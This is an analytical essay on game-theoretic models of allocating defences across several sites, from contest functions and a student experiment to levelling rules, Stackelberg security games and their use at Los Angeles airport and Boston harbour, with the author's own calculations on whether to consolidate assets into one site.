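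The benchmark holds only if effort costs the same per unit at any scale, with no fixed cost for opening a site and no spending that protects several sites at once. The attacker's prize must also be split across the sites in the same way as the defender's. Finally, the contest success function must depend only on the ratio of the two efforts, so that 10 against 5 carries the same risk as 2 against 1.

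Hausken describes a common alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. In its simplest form, the chance that a site falls is 1 / (1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*)), where *d* is the defender's effort, *a* is the attacker's, and *e* is about 2.718. A defence of 10 against an attack of 5 fails less than 1% of the time. If both sides divide their effort equally among five sites, each site has a defence of 2 against an attack of 1 and falls 27% of the time. If total efforts are fixed, a stronger defender would therefore rather defend one site than several, even when the total loss is the sum of the losses at each site.

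Whether the ratio rule or the difference rule is more realistic is an empirical question. Hausken quotes Hirshleifer's view that the ratio rule suits battles on open ground with full information, while the difference rule suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Breaking into a datacentre seems closer to the second kind of conflict. Unlike the ratio rule, the difference rule also gives an undefended site some chance of surviving an attack, which is plausible if the attacker may never find it.

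### What 96 students did

Kovenock and colleagues tested the two weakest-link models in a laboratory at Purdue University, where 96 undergraduates played in pairs by computer. Each pair had four targets, which the instructions called boxes to keep the language neutral. Success was always worth 200 tokens to the defender. The experiment had four versions, which combined either the lottery or the auction rule with a prize of either 40 or 80 tokens for the attacker.

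Each subject played under only one of the two rules, for 20 rounds with a low prize for the attacker and 20 with a high one. The experimenters drew new pairs every round and had everyone switch roles halfway through each set of 20. In each round, players could spend up to the value of their own prize, and they lost whatever they spent. After each round they saw what both sides had done. They took home $25 on average.

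| Version | Attacker's chance of success: predicted / observed | Average attack per site | Average defence per site | Attacks on at most one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, attacker's prize 40 | 52% / 51% | 3.2 / 4.4 | 16.1 / 19.4 | 0% / 54% |
| Lottery, attacker's prize 80 | 74% / 68% | 5.3 / 7.8 | 13.1 / 19.3 | 0% / 51% |
| Auction, attacker's prize 40 | 40% / 33% | 4.0 / 4.4 | 20.0 / 24.4 | 100% / 89% |
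| Auction, attacker's prize 80 | 69% / 68% | 6.3 / 7.7 | 15.6 / 15.8 | 100% / 81% |

The predicted chances of success were off by at most seven percentage points. The defenders, students who had presumably never seen the equations, also behaved much as the theory predicted, usually guarding either all four targets or none. In the lottery with the higher prize, the theory predicted that they would guard all four 83% of the time and none 17% of the time, and they did so 84% and 12% of the time. In the auction with the higher prize, the predictions were 62.5% and 37.5%, and the observed figures were 62% and 30%.

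Both sides spent more on average than the theory predicted, by 21% to 47% in the lottery and by almost nothing to 22% in the auction. Overspending is common in such experiments, and researchers have attributed it to errors of judgement, impulsiveness and the pleasure of winning. Defenders in the lottery with the higher prize lost an average of 14 tokens a round, when they could have broken even by spending nothing.

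The theory failed most clearly for attackers in the lottery. It predicted that they would always attack all four targets, but they did so only 24% of the time with the low prize and 32% with the high one. More than half the time they attacked one target or none, as if they were playing the auction. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people follow a rule of thumb, concentrating on getting one win because one is enough.

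This weakens the apparent success of the auction model. If people concentrate their attacks under either rule, the fact that they do so in the auction is poor evidence that they had worked out how to play it.

Players who attacked only one target seem to have lost little by it, so they had little reason to learn the theoretically correct strategy of attacking all four. Kovenock and colleagues matched the attacks they observed against randomly chosen defences from the same version of the game. In the lottery with the low prize, attacks on one target earned 3.8 tokens on average and attacks on all four earned 6.7, once cases of extreme overspending were removed. With every case included, the figures were 2.8 and 3.1. With the high prize and every case included, attacks on a single target did slightly better than attacks on all four.

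If real attackers concentrate their effort, the lottery payoffs in the earlier table exaggerate the harm from extra sites, but extra sites still hurt the defender. Under the lottery rule, a defender with four sites and prizes of 200 and 40 would have a payoff of about 62 if the attacker could strike only one site, chosen at random. That is nearly twice the 32 it gets when the attacker spreads its effort, but less than half the 139 it gets with a single site.

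A larger limitation for anyone choosing between one site and many is that every version of the experiment had four targets, so it did not test what happens when the number changes. The subjects were also students playing for small sums, with complete information about each other's prizes. An intelligence agency might well calculate more carefully. It might also concentrate its attacks on fewer targets for reasons outside the model, such as the added risk of discovery with each separate attempt.

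Kovenock and colleagues also offer an explanation for why periods of intense terrorist attacks are rare. In the auction equilibrium, even an attacker with no spending limit often launches no attack, because the defence makes most attacks unprofitable. In the example with one site, it launches none 80% of the time. The usual explanation is that terrorists lack the means to attack everything all the time, but a quiet period is only weak evidence of that. It is also no evidence that the defence is larger than it needs to be.

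### A larger prize and a limited budget

All the comparisons between one site and several kept the attacker's prize at 40. Yet a single site that takes over the contents of four might be worth more to an attacker than any of the four was, and the attacker would then put in more effort. The formulas show how much more it would have to be worth before consolidation lost its advantage. In the auction contest, one site with an attacker's prize of *v_A*′ does as well as *n* weakest-link sites with a prize of *v_A* when

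*v_A*′ = *n* × *v_A*

as long as the defender's payoff is still positive. With four sites, the prize would have to rise from 40 to 160. In the lottery, it would have to reach about 299, more than seven times its original value.

The prize would be expected to rise fourfold if the four sites held entirely different things and the attacker wanted all of them equally. In this additive case, consolidation makes no difference. If the sites hold close substitutes, putting them together adds little to the prize, and consolidation keeps most of its advantage. The objection that the models hold the prize fixed is fair, but it matters only as far as the assets are worth more to the attacker together than any one of them is alone.

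The other unrealistic assumption is that either side can buy as much effort as it likes at a constant price. In the lottery contest, a defender with four sites spends more than twice as much as a defender with one. A security team with a fixed budget couldn't increase its spending like that.

The classic model with fixed budgets is the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) dates the first mathematical version to 1921 and the first general method for unequal sides on three or more battlefields to 2006. A simpler variant, the General Lotto game, lets each side use more force on some occasions and less on others, as long as the average matches its budget.

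*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) gives the known solution for that variant under weakest-link loss. If there are *n* sites, the defender's budget is *X* and the attacker's is *Y*, the result depends only on the ratio *n* × *Y* / *X*. When this ratio is at most 1, the defender keeps every site with a probability of one minus half the ratio. Above 1, the probability is one divided by twice the ratio. A defender with a budget of 10 against an attacker with 5 keeps every site 75% of the time with one site, 50% with two and 20% with five. Each additional site has the same effect as adding another 5 to the attacker's budget in a one-site contest.

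## Dividing a fixed defence budget between sites

In the General Lotto game, neither side sees where the other has put its resources. A defender can keep some measures secret, such as the rules that trigger an alarm. But walls, gates and guard posts take months to build, and a patient attacker can study them before choosing a target. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses this situation for a government that cannot afford to protect everything.

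In Powell's baseline version, the government divides a fixed budget among several sites, and money spent at one does not protect the others. He also considers spending that protects every site at once, such as border defence. The attacker sees the allocation and strikes the one site where its expected gain is largest. That gain is the site's value to the attacker times the chance that the attack succeeds, and the chance falls as the government spends more there.

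### Levelling the targets

Suppose three sites are worth 100, 60 and 20 to both the attacker and the defender, and a site with spending *x* falls with probability e^(−*x*). Each unit of spending on a site then removes 63% of its remaining risk, so the first three units reduce the risk from 100% to 37%, 14% and 5%.

If the government spent nothing, the attacker would strike the first site and gain 100, so the first money should go there. Once the government has spent 0.51 units on that site, an attack on it yields 60 on average, the same as an attack on the second. Spending more on the first site alone would then achieve nothing, because the attacker would strike the second, so the government has to spend on both. With a budget of 2, it spends 1.26 units on the first site and 0.74 on the second, and an attack on either yields 28.5 on average. The third site gets nothing, because an attack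 there would yield only 20, even though it would be certain to succeed. It would receive money only if the budget exceeded 2.71.

| How the government divides 2 units | Spending at the three sites | Where the attacker strikes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the most valuable site | 2 / 0 / 0 | Second site | 60 |
| Equal shares | 0.67 / 0.67 / 0.67 | First site | 51.3 |
| In proportion to value | 1.11 / 0.67 / 0.22 | First site | 32.9 |
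| Levelled | 1.26 / 0.74 / 0 | First or second site | 28.5 |

Sandler and Siqueira explain in *Games and Terrorism* (2008) that Powell's government divides its budget to make the attacker's best expected gain as small as possible, even when the attacker's gains differ from the government's losses. This works for the government because under any other division, the site that the attacker prefers is at least as vulnerable as it would have been under this one. Once the sites are equally attractive to the attacker, the government can also leave the one it would least mind losing very slightly weaker, so that the attacker chooses it.

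Levelling also means that a site should generally get more money if it becomes harder to defend, contrary to the usual advice to spend money where it does the most good. If each unit spent at the first site had only half its previous effect, the government would raise its spending there from 1.26 to 1.67 and cut spending at the second site to 0.33. An attack on either site would then yield about 43.

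A defender may treat the chance of attack at each site as fixed, like the chance of a flood. In Sandler and Siqueira's two-site illustration, such a defender concentrates too heavily on one site because it ignores the attacker's move to the other.

*Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) derives the same levelling rule for a model in which each unit of spending prevents a fixed amount of damage. The defender spreads partial protection over many sites when facing an attacker, but if the threat doesn't react, the defender can do best by protecting some sites fully and others not at all, with at most one partly protected.

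They also show that a defender whose budget grows never needs to take protection away from a site, so it can build up its defences in stages. This holds only if there is one kind of resource. In their counterexample, an attack would do damage of 2 at one site and 1 at the other. A defender with one unit of, say, guards should put it at the larger site, which lowers the damage there to 1. If two units of a different resource arrive later, the defender should move the guards to the smaller site and put the new resource at the larger one, which lowers the damage at each to 0.4. If the guards stay where they are, the defender can't get both sites below 0.68.

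### One strong site or five weaker ones

Levelling tells a defender how to protect the sites it has, but not how many to have. The following calculation, which is not in any of these papers, uses Powell's baseline to compare the two. Let the assets have total value *V*, and let the defender have a budget *B*. With one site, the whole budget goes there:

expected loss = *V* × e^(−*B*)

With *n* equal sites, levelling gives each of them *B*/*n*. The attacker strikes one, and the cost of losing it follows the earlier rule *V* × (*k*/*n*)^*g* with *k* = 1:

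expected loss = *V* × (1/*n*)^*g* × e^(−*B*/*n*)

Consolidation has the lower loss when

*B* > *g* × *n* × ln(*n*) / (*n* − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For five sites and additive loss (*g* = 1), the break-even budget is about 2.0. With a budget of 1, the expected loss is 37% of the total value for one site and 16% for five. With a budget of 3, it is 5% for one site and 11% for five. A defender with little money can't make even one site safe, so it does better by limiting what a single attack can take. A defender with more money can make one site so strong that this limit is no longer worth the weaker protection.

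Each unit of budget cuts a site's risk by 63%. If a unit is $100 million, the break-even budget for five sites is about $200 million. The break-even point can also be stated as the risk one site would still face if it received the whole budget, which may be easier to judge.

| *g* | Break-even budget for five sites | Consolidation wins if the single site's risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weakest-link) | 0 | 100% |
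| 0.5 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 (additive) | 2.0 | 13% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.8% |

Under weakest-link loss, where a breach of any one site causes the full loss, consolidation is better for the defender at any budget because splitting the money makes every site weaker. Under best-shot loss, where the defender loses everything only if every site is breached, dispersal is always better because a single attack can't breach two or more sites.

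In the lottery and auction contests, the number of sites made no difference under additive loss, because a site with a fifth of the defence also faced a fifth of the attack. Here the attack is equally strong whatever the prize is worth, and a site with a fifth of the budget is much weaker.

In this calculation, a moderate number of sites can also be worse than either one site or many. With a budget of 3 and additive loss, the expected loss is 5.0% for one site, 11.2% for two, 12.3% for three, 11.0% for five and 7.4% for ten. It falls below the single-site figure only with 17 or more sites. A defender who moves from one site to three may therefore more than double its expected loss.

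These results assume that the attacker makes a single attack and that risk follows the e^(−*x*) rule, under which the risk at one site falls quickly towards zero as spending rises. If the attacker could strike all five sites at once, the dispersed loss at a budget of 1 would be 82% instead of 16%. If the risk were instead 1/(1 + *x*), one unit of spending would halve it, but reducing it to 10% would take nine. Under additive loss, the expected loss would then be 1/(1 + *B*) of the total for one site and 1/(*n* + *B*) for *n* sites, so dispersal would give the lower loss at every budget. Researchers often use the exponential rule because it is convenient, not because anyone has measured it. The case for consolidating separate assets therefore depends on whether money can buy a very low risk at one site.

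### When the defender does not know what the attacker wants

The levelling procedure assumes that the government knows how much the attacker values each site. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, drop this assumption. A less technical account, also called *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), criticises earlier game models for concentrating all protection on the few targets that look most attractive. It would be unwise for the United States to spend its whole security budget on smallpox, for example, since an attacker may have no access to the virus or may fear an epidemic at home.

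The simplest version of the model has two sites. The defender knows what it would lose at each but has only a probability distribution over what each is worth to the attacker. The attacker knows how much it values each site, observes the defences and attacks the site where that value times the chance of success is larger. Each extra dollar spent at a site reduces its risk by less than the one before, and no finite amount makes a site perfectly safe.

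With a limited budget, it can be best to leave one site unprotected, even if an attack there is certain to succeed. In Powell's model, the attacker would never choose the unprotected site. Here it might, but the defender can accept that risk if the site is worth much less than the other. This is more likely when the budget is small and the sites differ greatly in value. Bier contrasts this with American practice after 2001, when Congress guaranteed every state 0.75% of a counter-terrorism grant programme, whatever its risk.

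The defender may prefer a site to be less secure even when more security would be free. An invented example shows why. Suppose the defender would lose 100 from a successful attack on a major site and 20 from one on a minor site. An attack on the major site has a 50% chance of success, which the defender can't change. The minor site could be worth anything from zero to twice as much to the attacker as the major one, with every ratio in that range equally likely.

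| Chance that an attack on the minor site succeeds | Chance that the attacker chooses the minor site | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | 0% | 50.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 30.0 |
| 80% | 69% | 26.6 |
| 100% | 75% | 27.5 |

Making the minor site very safe sends every attack to the major one. The defender does best if attacks on the minor site succeed about 80% of the time, so even a free upgrade that lowered that rate would leave the defender worse off. Bier points out that any site, however important, can be too secure in this sense if the others are weak enough. She adds that occasional small or moderate attacks could be a sign that the defence is working. A security official would find that hard to argue after an attack, and the argument would be wrong if the small losses gave the attacker money, experience or publicity for a larger attack.

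The same effect explains why one defender in charge of both sites does better than two who each protect their own. When one owner adds security, part of the owner's benefit comes from sending the attacker to the neighbour. That part only transfers risk between the two, and the neighbour responds by spending more as well. Suppose each site is worth 10 units, the e^(−*x*) rule applies, and the attacker picks each site with probability equal to its share of their combined vulnerability. A single defender would spend 1.61 units at each site, leaving an attack on either with a 20% chance of success, at a total cost of 5.22, including the expected loss. Two separate owners would spend 2.01 each and reduce that chance to 13%, but their total cost would rise to 5.36 because the extra spending exceeds the expected loss it prevents.

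According to Sandler and Siqueira, the finding that central allocation is better goes back to a 1988 model in which two target countries choose their defences separately. In that model, better intelligence about the attackers' preferred targets can make matters worse, because it intensifies the race between the two countries.

Bier's account extends the model to many sites of equal value to the defender, who can't tell which ones the attacker prefers. The defender has no fixed budget and spends only what is worth spending. As the number of sites grows, each one is less likely to be the target, but protecting it costs the same. Eventually a single defender does best to protect none of them. If each site is worth 10 units and the e^(−*x*) rule applies, the defender should spend 0.69 at each of five sites but nothing once there are ten. If the sites have separate owners, each may keep spending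 to push the attacker towards the others, and their total spending can grow without limit.

This result doesn't mean that many sites are safe without guards, because the attacker still strikes one and the defender loses that site's value. Under weakest-link loss, losing any one site is as bad as losing them all.

When there are many targets, Bier suggests making attack itself less attractive, through intelligence work, retaliation or incentives for peaceful behaviour. In the model, the attacker has an outside option, the value of what it could do instead of attacking, and stays away if no site offers more. Raising a low outside option makes defence more worthwhile, because a little more protection may then deter the attack altogether, but once the option is high and an attack is already unlikely, raising it further makes defence less worthwhile. This is why countries spend little on protection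 against their allies.

### Whether to show the defences

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson also find that the defender should make its allocation public. A defender can always publish the same allocation it would have chosen in secret, and it may do better by choosing one that steers the attacker. An attacker that knows the most valuable site is well protected may strike a less valuable one or stay away.

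Visible defences get their advantage over hidden ones from deterrence or from differences in how the two sides value the sites. In the model by Golany and colleagues, an attack costs the attacker nothing, and the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. Visible defences then have no advantage, and the levelling rule is the same whether or not the attacker can see the defences.

Bier describes several cases in which it is better to hide defences. An air marshal can't be split between two flights, so an airline with too few marshals should hide which flights have one. Some hackers prefer well-defended systems because breaking into them brings prestige. Others don't know which computer holds the valuable files, and a conspicuous defence would reveal it. Defenders sometimes exploit this ignorance with honeypots, which are worthless machines that look valuable.

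Spending can also reveal where a defence is weak. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, examines a defender who knows that one site is more vulnerable than it looks. Spending more on that site would reduce the loss from an attack there, but the attacker might infer from the spending where to strike. Powell finds that secrecy generally matters more, so the defender should divide its budget as if it did not know about the weakness. But if an extra dollar does more good at the more vulnerable site, fixing the weakness may be worth revealing it. Publishing a budget is therefore safest when the attacker could have discovered the weaknesses without it.

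### Forty-seven American cities

*Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) applies a model of this type to 47 American urban areas. The budget is the $675 million that the federal Urban Area Security Initiative gave them in 2004. Each area's value is an existing estimate of its expected property losses from terrorism, from $413 million for New York to $0.2 million for Fresno. An attack on an area with *c* million dollars of defence spending succeeds with probability e^(−λ*c*), where λ is the effectiveness of defence. Cutting that probability by 63% takes $100 million at λ = 0.01 and $20 million at λ = 0.05.

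If the attacker optimises, the government should protect 6 areas when λ is 0.01, 25 when it is 0.05 and all 47 when it is 1. A higher λ means that each dollar achieves more, so it takes less spending to make the large cities no more attractive to the attacker than the smaller ones. The 2004 grants went to all 47 areas and were much more even than they would be under levelling. The last column of the table applies the levelling rule to the published values.

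| Urban area | Expected property loss ($ million) | Actual 2004 grant ($ million) | Levelled, λ = 0.01 ($ million) | Levelled, λ = 0.05 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 413 | 47 | 298 | 107 |
| Chicago | 115 | 34 | 171 | 82 |
| San Francisco | 57 | 26 | 100 | 68 |
| Washington, D.C. | 36 | 29 | 54 | 59 |
| Los Angeles | 34 | 40 | 49 | 57 |
| Philadelphia | 21 | 23 | 0.5 | 48 |
| Fresno | 0.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

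When λ is 0.01, levelling reduces the expected loss from an attack to $21 million. Under the actual grants, the attacker would choose New York, and the expected loss would be $258 million. When λ is 0.05, the expected loss would be about $2 million with levelling and about $39 million under the actual grants.

The comparison is probably too harsh on the government. It assumes that New York had no protection except the grant and that an attack on a city without a grant always succeeds. Property losses also leave out deaths, and an estimate of expected losses already includes somebody's view of where attacks are likely. The number of cities worth protecting also depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows. Even so, a grant to Fresno makes sense in this model only if defence is so effective that the larger cities are already very safe.

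### Attackers who do not optimise

Critics of game theory object that it assumes terrorists know and calculate more than they really do. Shan and Zhuang test how much this matters with a model in which the attacker is strategic with some probability and otherwise chooses targets in a fixed pattern that ignores the defences. They compare a government that wrongly assumes a strategic attacker with one that wrongly assumes a fixed pattern.

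In one case, λ is 0.01 and a non-strategic attacker picks New York or Chicago with equal probability. A government that relies on this divides its whole budget between those two cities. Its expected loss is $7.5 million if the attacker is non-strategic, but a strategic attacker strikes San Francisco, which has no protection, and the loss is $57 million. A government that levels its defences has an expected loss of $21 million against either attacker, so it does better unless the chance that the attacker is non-strategic exceeds 73%.

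That was the lowest threshold among the twelve combinations of effectiveness and attack pattern in the main analysis. When Shan and Zhuang varied the budget from zero to $2 billion, the threshold stayed above 58%, though they acknowledge it can fall below 50% in extreme cases. If the non-strategic attacker is equally likely to choose any of the 47 areas, the two approaches give the same allocation.

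These results support levelling as a cautious choice when the defender doesn't know how carefully the attacker plans. But the study assumes that a strategic attacker values the cities exactly as the government does, and that the government knows the pattern a non-strategic attacker would follow. The comparison doesn't cover a strategic attacker who wants something the government hasn't thought of.

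*Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* (Wang and Bier, 2012) addresses that gap for the ten urban areas with the highest expected losses. In the model, the attacker cares about several attributes of a city, and the government is unsure how much weight the attacker gives each one. One attribute, which the government cannot observe, represents whatever it has overlooked. Wang and Bier estimate the weights from experts' rankings of the most and least attractive cities to attack, since intelligence analysts find rankings easier to give than numbers.

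They tried the method on two hypothetical experts. When the model included only property losses and population, the unseen attribute received 31% of the weight for one expert and 40% for the other. After they added air departures and bridge traffic, those weights fell to 24% and 18%. The second expert had ranked Houston fourth and Philadelphia last, but the smaller model gave Houston only modest funding and Philadelphia a relatively large amount because of its population. The larger model matched the expert's ranking much better.

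Because the experts were invented, the weights contain no information about real terrorists. A large weight on the unseen attribute is still useful, because it suggests that the government's list of what the attacker wants is incomplete. The method can't detect a motive that the experts have also missed, and a government that levels its defences according to the wrong list may leave the attacker's preferred site undefended.

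## Stackelberg security games: guards the attacker can observe

Unlike walls, guards can move between sites from day to day. An attacker who watches for a few weeks may learn how often each site is guarded and still not know where the guards will be tomorrow. Stackelberg security games model this situation. Economists first used Stackelberg games to study two competing firms, one of which moves first. In a security game, the defender moves first by deciding how to schedule its guards, and the attacker responds.

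### The standard game

The defender has fewer guards than sites, and each guard can protect one site at a time. Every day the defender assigns the guards to sites at random, using probabilities it has fixed in advance. These probabilities determine each site's coverage, which is the chance that it has a guard when an attack comes. The attacker learns the coverage of every site but not that day's assignment. It attacks one site once, and the game ends.

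Each site has four payoffs, one for each side if the attacker finds a guard there and one for each side if it doesn't. A guard at a site that isn't attacked doesn't change either side's payoff. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which an attack on a guarded site is worth 5 to the defender and −10 to the attacker, while an attack on an unguarded site is worth −20 to the defender and 30 to the attacker. If the site has a 60% chance of being guarded, the attacker's expected payoff is 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10 = 6. Above 75%, the expected payoff is negative, so the attacker would do better not to attack.

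Suppose the defender has two such sites and one guard. If the guard always stands at the same site, the attacker strikes the other one and the defender loses 20. If the defender instead tosses a coin each morning to choose the site, even an attacker who knows the odds has to guess where the guard is that day. The attacker can then expect only 10 at either site, and the defender's expected loss falls to 7.5.

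Committing to a schedule can even be better than keeping all options open. An and Tambe show this in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* with a small game between a leader, who moves first, and a follower, who sees what the leader has committed to. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays *c* | Follower plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays *a* | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
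| Leader plays *b* | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

*a* gives the leader one more than *b*, whatever the follower does. If both sides choose at the same time, the leader plays *a*, so the follower plays *c* and the leader gets 3. If the leader can commit to *b*, the follower prefers *d* and the leader gets 4. If the leader commits to an even chance of *a* or *b*, the follower still prefers *d* and the leader gets 4.5 on average. The leader can keep raising the chance of *a* until it reaches two in three, where the follower does equally well with *c* or *d*. The leader then averages 4.67 if the follower plays *d* but only 2.67 if it plays *c*.

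Most of the research uses the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the attacker strikes the site where its expected payoff is highest and, if several sites tie, picks the one that is best for the defender. The defender chooses the schedule that gives it the best result against an attacker who responds this way.

Real attackers have no reason to break ties in the defender's favour. *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018), a survey of the field, gives the usual justification for assuming they do, which is that the defender can normally settle the tie with a very slight change to the schedule, as in Powell's budget model. In An and Tambe's game, a leader who plays *a* 66% of the time makes *d* strictly better for the follower and still gets 4.66. Assuming instead that the attacker breaks ties against the defender leads to a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, but some games don't have one. In An and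 Tambe's game, the leader's payoff would rise as the chance of *a* approached two in three and then drop sharply at two in three, so no choice would be the best.

### ORIGAMI with three sites and one guard

There are about 17 trillion ways to place 10 guards at 100 sites. Kiekintveld and colleagues avoid listing them by working only with the 100 coverages, one for each site. Their ORIGAMI algorithm makes sites equally attractive to the attacker, much as Powell's rule for dividing a budget does, but it allocates guard time instead of money. It works whenever a guard at the attacked site helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

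An invented example has one guard and three sites.

| Site | Attacker's payoff: no guard / guard | Defender's payoff: no guard / guard |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 / −20 | −100 / 0 |
| Medium | 60 / −20 | −50 / 0 |
| Small | 20 / −20 | −30 / 0 |

If *U* is the attacker's payoff at an unguarded site and *C* its payoff when the site has a guard, lowering its expected payoff there to *x* takes a coverage of

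(*U* − *x*) / (*U* − *C*)

The algorithm starts with the large site, which the attacker would strike if there were no guard. Coverage of 40/120, or 33%, lowers the attacker's expected payoff there to 60, the same as at the medium site. The algorithm then checks whether it can lower the payoff at both sites to 20, to match the small one. That would take 67% coverage at the large site and 50% at the medium one, a total of 117%, but a single guard can supply only 100%.

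The small site therefore gets no coverage, and the algorithm divides the guard's remaining 67% between the other two. Each percentage point of coverage lowers the attacker's expected payoff by 1.2 at the large site and 0.8 at the medium one, so the algorithm keeps the two payoffs equal by adding two points at the large site for every three at the medium one. The large site ends up with 60% coverage and the medium site with 40%. An attack on either has an expected payoff of 28, which is more than the 20 from attacking the unguarded small site.

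With more guards, the algorithm would keep adding sites until it ran out of guard time or one site had a guard all the time. Extra coverage can't make that site less attractive to the attacker, so there would be no point in making the others less attractive than it is.

The attacker's payoffs alone determine these coverages, and the defender's losses matter only for breaking the tie. The defender would lose 40 on average from an attack on the large site and 30 from one on the medium site, so in the strong equilibrium the attacker strikes the medium site. The defender can bring this about by moving one percentage point of coverage from the medium site to the large one. The attacker then expects 28.8 at the medium site and 26.8 at the large one, and the defender's expected loss is 30.5. That loss would be 50 if the guard never left the large site, and 67 if the guard spent a third of the time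 at each site.

The tie-break can matter far more than this. In the 2018 survey's example, two guards protect four sites, and the best schedule makes all four equally attractive to the attacker. The defender's expected loss is 0.5 if the attacker strikes the site that is best for the defender, and 4.7 if it strikes the one that is worst.

### One site or several with an imperfect guard

Security games normally take the number of sites as given. The following calculation, which is not in any of these papers, uses the standard game to compare one site with several. Let the assets have total value *V*, and let one guard stop an attack on a guarded site with probability *e*. If there is only one site, the guard never leaves it:

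expected loss = *V* × (1 − *e*)

With *n* equal sites, each has a coverage of 1/*n*, so an attack on any of them fails with probability *e*/*n*. Under additive loss, this gives:

expected loss = (*V*/*n*) × (1 − *e*/*n*)

One site has the lower loss when

*e* > *n* / (*n* + 1)

The guard therefore has to stop more than 67% of attacks for one site to beat two, 83% to beat five and 91% to beat ten. Under weakest-link loss, one site is better however poor the guard is, as long as *e* is above zero.

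| Chance that the guard stops an attack | Loss with one site | Loss with five sites, additive | Loss with five sites, weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% of *V* | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 18% | 90% |
| 83% | 17% | 17% | 83% |
| 95% | 5% | 16% | 81% |
| 100% | 0% | 16% | 80% |

With five sites, the quality of the guard makes little difference, because the guard is away from any given site 80% of the time. Under additive loss, even a perfect guard lowers the loss only from 20% to 16%. With a single site, the guard is always present, so any improvement applies to every attack. A defender with a mediocre guard should therefore spread out assets that have separate value, and a defender who consolidates them should pay for a better guard.

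Here, five sites with additive loss are worse than one if the single site's risk is below 17%, which is close to the 13% for a fixed budget. This break-even point also moves in the same way when the assets partly replace one another. For one site to beat five, the guard has to stop 61% of attacks when *g*, the exponent from the earlier rule, is 0.5, and 97% when *g* is 2.

A defender with several guards could station them all at the single site. If each guard independently stops 60% of attacks, two guards leave an expected loss of 16% at one site and 15% at five, under additive loss. With three guards, the expected loss is 6% at one site and 13% at five. Consolidation can therefore work without any one guard being excellent, but only if the guards fail independently.

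### Los Angeles, the air marshals and Boston

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a security game since August 2007. Their program, ARMOR, chooses which inbound roads get a vehicle checkpoint and which of the eight terminals get a dog patrol. Before ARMOR, the police kept one checkpoint in place all day and moved it in a fixed sequence, which an observer could have worked out. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) brought together the evidence on whether the change helped.

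According to the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protect the terminals better than six teams that visit every terminal equally often at random. This comparison assumes that the model's payoffs and its description of the attacker are correct. To test that description, researchers had volunteers plan raids on pirates' gold in a computer game that stood in for the terminals. ARMOR's schedule did better than the uniform one in every version, whether the volunteers saw all of the defence, part of it or none. The volunteers were not terrorists, but the result suggests that the schedule doesn't depend on an attacker who calculates perfectly.

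The evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, police found firearms at seven checkpoint stops, including 22 at one stop. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody knows how many weapons got through, and the police treat their arrest statistics as sensitive. Even a comparison with earlier years would have been hard to interpret, because a larger budget had allowed the police to run several checkpoints a day instead of one.

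The evaluation also could not measure deterrence, which may be the main benefit, because that would mean counting attacks that never happened. Switching the system on and off to compare results would be impractical and possibly unethical. The evaluation left out ARMOR's costs and any delays it caused travellers. Taylor and colleagues would count an attack that moved from the airport to another target as a success. That is reasonable for airport police, but not for a defender who owns both targets.

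The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a similar program, IRIS, for international flights since October 2009. Its scheduling problem is larger, with thousands of flights a day, and each marshal's flights have to form a tour that one person can fly. The service doesn't publish how it rates the risk of each flight, so outsiders can't check the payoffs behind the schedule.

In April 2011 the US Coast Guard began using PROTECT to schedule boat patrols in Boston harbour. The model assumes an attacker who is more likely to choose a better target but sometimes picks a worse one, rather than a perfectly rational attacker. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) reports that the Coast Guard called the deployment a success. An and Tambe report that the evaluation compared PROTECT's patrols with human-planned ones and had a team of mock attackers analyse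 the defences. These tests can show that patrols have become harder to predict or exploit, but not how many attacks the patrols have prevented. Defense Media Network reports that the project team chose Boston partly for its relatively simple geography, so it was also a fairly easy place to start.

### How computer security differs

The *n*/(*n* + 1) rule doesn't apply to encryption, access controls and alarms. A dog team protects one terminal at a time, so an attacker can gain by predicting where it will be, but these defences work at every site all day. The defender has to decide how strong to make each site, which is the fixed-budget problem.

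Skilled people, on the other hand, are scarce and can move between tasks. An and Tambe describe audit games, in which an organisation has more suspicious accesses to private data than its staff can investigate, so it inspects a random selection. It also chooses how severely to punish violations. Harsher punishment deters more employees but creates a hostile workplace, which harms the organisation too. An AI company worried about theft by its own staff faces a fairly similar problem.

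Punishment matters less to a foreign intelligence agency, which may lose only some time and a few tools when an intrusion fails. If the attacker in the three-site example no longer loses 20 on meeting a guard, its expected payoff rises from 28 to 37.5, even after the defender adjusts the schedule. To make every site unprofitable to attack, the defender would then need a full-time guard at each of the three, whereas with the penalty the time of slightly more than two guards would be enough.

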